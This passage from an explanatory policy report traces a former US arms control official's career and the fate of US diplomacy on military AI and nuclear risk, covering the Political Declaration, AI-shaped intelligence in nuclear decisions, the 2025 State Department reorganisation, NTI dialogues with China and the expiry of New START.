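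Kahn defended the declaration on other grounds, arguing that it covered all military uses of AI, while most diplomacy had concentrated on autonomous weapons. He also argued that Cold War governments had reduced the danger of accidental war through many modest measures that reinforced one another. But several of those measures, such as the Washington-Moscow hotline, directly involved the two main rivals, and neither China nor Russia has joined the declaration. Depp, who supported it, warned that talking only to countries that already agree "does little to change behavior".

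It is also hard to tell whether the endorsers are following the declaration. Steene and Jenks note that its auditing measure gives access only to a country's own defence staff. Kimball and Giacomo asked Stewart about reports that Israel was using an AI system called Lavender to choose targets in Gaza with little human checking, and whether this was the automation bias the declaration was meant to prevent. She said it was the kind of problem countries should guard against, but would not discuss the reports. Israel had not endorsed the declaration.

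A voluntary arrangement also depends on its sponsor staying interested, and Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes how US policy turned away from multilateral leadership on military AI in 2025.

### What if AI supplies the information?

A president could keep sole authority over nuclear weapons and still act on information that AI has distorted. Shanahan, an American lieutenant general, argues that this is harder to prevent than a machine launching missiles by itself, which governments can simply forbid. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many ordinary military networks feed information into them. An error in an AI tool that analyses satellite images, or in a chatbot's summary for an intelligence officer, could pass through several people before it reached the president. The president and senior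 officials might not know that AI had been involved, and if missiles seemed to be on their way, they might have only minutes to find out.

Slovic and Lin (2026) make a related argument from psychology in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They argue that in a crisis, AI could overwhelm leaders with information and worsen their existing blind spots.

Players in the exercise that Dean's bureau sponsored trusted machines too little rather than too much, which complicates the argument. They were unfamiliar with AI, though, and officials who use it every day may behave differently. Distrust would not help much if officials did not know which reports AI had shaped. Shanahan therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

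The Americans replied that AI could also make decisions safer. Bell said it might give leaders high-quality information, and Dean stressed training against automation bias. On paper, the 2022 pledge addresses the objection better than either of them did, because it requires human involvement in "informing" the decision. But the nuclear powers have not agreed what that involvement means. It could mean that an analyst checks every warning against the raw data, or only that an analyst glances at a screen and approves.

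The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported that speakers at a workshop on AI and nuclear command were less worried about AI results that people had time to check than about those meant to support a rapid decision, which nobody could verify before acting.

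## What became of Dean and of this work after January 2025?

Dean took charge of the bureau again on 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office and Mallory Stewart, a political appointee, left. He ran it for about 15 weeks. Someone had to approve papers and answer foreign governments while the president chose a successor and the Senate considered the choice. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, the "first assistant", normally the principal deputy, becomes the acting head by default, though the president can pick someone else. An official who steps in at the start of a presidency can usually serve for up to 300 days.

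Lists of office-holders give 5 May as the end of Dean's service, but NTI confirms only that he joined the organization that month. Paul Watzlavick then led the bureau as Senior Bureau Official until July.

No speech, interview or signed document from Dean's 15 weeks seems to be public. The annual compliance report is due by law on 15 April, so overseeing the 2025 edition was probably one of his main tasks. On 22 April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan to reorganise the department. Dean left about two weeks later, after 22 years there, and does not appear to have publicly explained why.

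He may also have had some connection with Sandia National Laboratories. His biography appears among the staff pages of its Cooperative Monitoring Center, which works on technical cooperation in international security. The page is undated and lists no position for him at Sandia. It describes him as the "former" principal deputy but still a civil servant, so it probably dates from around the time he left government. It could be left over from a workshop or a planned appointment. His NTI biography does not mention Sandia.

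### The end of the bureau

In July 2025 the department merged Dean's old bureau with the bureau for nonproliferation, which had worked to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw leads the combined Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN). Rubio also created a Bureau of Emerging Threats and moved the bureaus for counterterrorism and for narcotics and law enforcement under the same under secretary, who now oversees five bureaus instead of three.

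That under secretary, Thomas DiNanno, had temporarily run Dean's bureau from 2019 to 2021. DiNanno (2026) called the merger "long overdue" in his written testimony for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, and said the two bureaus had often been at odds. Their subjects overlap, since the same treaty can limit existing arsenals and discourage new ones. But most of the successes he listed for ACN came from the nonproliferation side, including agreements on civil nuclear trade, more than 100 diplomatic protests to stop shipments of missile parts, and a doubling of visa refusals to keep foreigners away from sensitive technology. On arms control, he reported "significant progress" in talks with other nuclear powers but named no agreement.

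Military AI probably now belongs to the Bureau of Emerging Threats. DiNanno told the senators that this bureau leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security and also covers cyberspace, outer space and the seabed. It had also worked on the inspection of a Chinese research station in Antarctica. The Office of Emerging Security Challenges in Dean's bureau covered nearly the same subjects, including the polar regions, so the new bureau seems to have taken over much of that office's work. This makes it hard to accept DiNanno's claim that the department had previously failed to anticipate how adversaries might use new technology against the United States.

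The purpose of the work has changed more than its subjects. Dean had asked other governments to accept rules for their own armed forces that the United States had also accepted. DiNanno described the new bureau's task as countering "malicious uses" of AI by adversaries, imposing consequences on them for it, and promoting American AI security as the international standard. His account of the bureau did not mention limits on how the US military uses AI.

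DiNanno did mention one arms control use for AI, which was to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. Trump had proposed the idea to the United Nations in September 2025. DiNanno said ACN was trying to bring this about "in the very near term" but did not explain how it would work.

### At the Nuclear Threat Initiative

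Lynn Rusten led Dean's programme at NTI from 2018 to 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. The programme brings together officials and experts from rival countries, develops proposals and lobbies for them. A September 2026 job notice, NTI's *Senior Program Officer/Director, Global Nuclear Policy Program (GNPP)*, describes a team that starts "the tough and detailed conversations governments aren't having". The successful candidate would report to Dean and help run NTI's work with Congress on nuclear policy.

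NTI's biography of Dean lists AI and emerging technology among his areas of expertise, along with nuclear weapons policy and US relations with China and Russia. It links to only one publication, which is about nuclear-weapon-free zones, regions whose countries have agreed by treaty to keep nuclear weapons out. Five such zones cover Latin America and the Caribbean, Africa, Southeast Asia, the South Pacific and Central Asia.

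In *Amplifying Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Leadership*, Dean, Jaworek and Melamed (2026) argue that the treaties creating these zones need attention because nuclear rivalry is growing and some governments are again talking about acquiring nuclear weapons or basing them abroad. Most zones lack strong institutions to put their treaties into practice. The paper recommends permanent secretariats, exercises to test how a zone would handle new threats, and a caucus through which the five zones could coordinate at the United Nations. It draws on a year of consultations and on workshops in Latin America and Africa.

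The zones also have a legal problem of the kind Dean used to handle. Each treaty has a protocol in which the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members, but several of these promises carry reservations or still await ratification. President Obama sent the protocols for Africa and the South Pacific to the US Senate in 2011, the year Dean took over the Treaty Office, and the Senate has never approved them.

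Dean's support for the zones is consistent with his earlier opposition to a worldwide ban on nuclear weapons. Australia, which Daniel Hurst had asked him about in 2024, for example, belongs to the South Pacific zone and also relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence.

On technology, Dean and his co-authors say only that the zones should manage risks where nuclear weapons meet "new technologies" and look for ways to use such technologies in disarmament. They do not mention AI. Dean seems to have published nothing on military AI since leaving government, and no interview or speech by him on it has come to light. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), an NTI report, examined the risks and opportunities that AI presents for nuclear security. Dean was not one of its five authors, but Patricia Jaworek worked on both that report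 and the paper on zones.

His part in NTI's work with China is also unclear. In October 2025 NTI's co-chairs, Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn, led a delegation to Beijing for talks on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government checks its own safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. NTI named three former officials in the delegation but not Dean, though unnamed staff members also went.

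The talks overlapped with his old job. Participants suggested working together on the weaknesses that AI and cyberattacks could create in nuclear systems, according to NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026). They liked fail-safe reviews partly because each country could carry one out alone, without a treaty, verification or a duty to share the results. Like the Political Declaration, these reviews are therefore easier to start than arms control negotiations, but a country can't know how thoroughly a rival has carried out either one.

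In March 2026, NTI also began a two-year series of discussions with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, led by NTI's new chief executive, Christine Wormuth. In April it held a private meeting in which a Chinese specialist, Tianjiao Jiang, spoke about obstacles to US-Chinese talks on nuclear weapons and AI. NTI did not name Dean in its account of that meeting either. As head of the nuclear programme, he may well have helped plan all this work, but what he said in any of it is not public.

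### New START expires

The treaty Dean had helped draft expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, Devyatkin (2026) warned that the treaty's end could start an unconstrained arms race.

DiNanno told the senators that the treaty was "always destined to expire", because it allowed only one extension and the Biden administration had used it in 2021. That is correct, but the two governments could have kept to its limits voluntarily. In September 2025, President Putin offered to do so for a year if Washington did the same. Trump responded in January, "We'll just do a better agreement" (Averre, 2026, *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*).

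NTI wanted both countries to keep the limits. *Statement from NTI President and CEO Christine E. Wormuth*, issued before the treaty expired, also called for them to resume exchanging data and revive the Bilateral Consultative Commission, on which Dean had been the American commissioner. He would have been an obvious person to make that case, but he does not seem to have published a comment of his own on the expiry.

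Both sides saw shortcomings in New START. Wormuth, in *Christine Wormuth on the Expiration of the New START Treaty*, called its expiry "the beginning of a dangerous new era" but conceded that the treaty had been "built for the past 15 years, not the next 15". DiNanno complained that it had covered neither Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons nor any of China's. They disagreed over whether old limits were better than none while governments negotiated new ones. DiNanno also blamed the treaty for enabling China's nuclear build-up, but he offered no evidence, and it is hard to see why limits on American and Russian forces would have caused China to build more.

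Trump raised nuclear reductions with Xi and Putin at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026. *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (Höller, 2026) reports that this surprised many observers. The prospects were poor. Averre pointed out that the three governments had yet to agree on what to negotiate, and Trump had just suggested that everyone give up nuclear weapons altogether.

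Some arms control specialists hoped for less. NTI's blog post *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), published around the time of the summit, said that clear instructions from the leaders to begin expert talks would be a significant result. The three countries are now due to discuss nuclear risk reduction, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Such talks could lead to better warning of missile tests or more reliable crisis communications, but they would not replace the limits that expired in February.

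### Who still supports rules for military AI?

The United States does not seem to have formally withdrawn from the Political Declaration, but it has stopped promoting the declaration as Dean did. DiNanno testified in March 2026 about drones, undersea cables and submarine repairs in Australia, but did not mention the declaration or its working groups. Because the declaration is non-binding, the United States can let it lapse without announcing it.

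The change was clearest at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, which ended on the day New START expired. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration on military AI, and that the United States and China both declined. At the 2024 summit, the United States had supported the "Blueprint for Action" and China had stayed out, so Dean could present China that year as the main absentee from such agreements.

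Trump and Xi nevertheless discussed the subject again in Shenzhen. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

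Presidents Biden and Xi had put their November 2024 agreement in writing, but it applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Ford (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that when most people consider AI and nuclear weapons, they first think of this danger, that a leader will hand the choice of nuclear war to a machine. Bessent's description is much broader and, taken literally, would include conventional strikes and cyberattacks, which Dean's May 2024 promise did not cover.

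It is also vague and, like the 2022 pledge on nuclear weapons, does not define human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Without an agreed text, the two armed forces have no common wording to put into their orders, and either government could later deny that it had promised anything.
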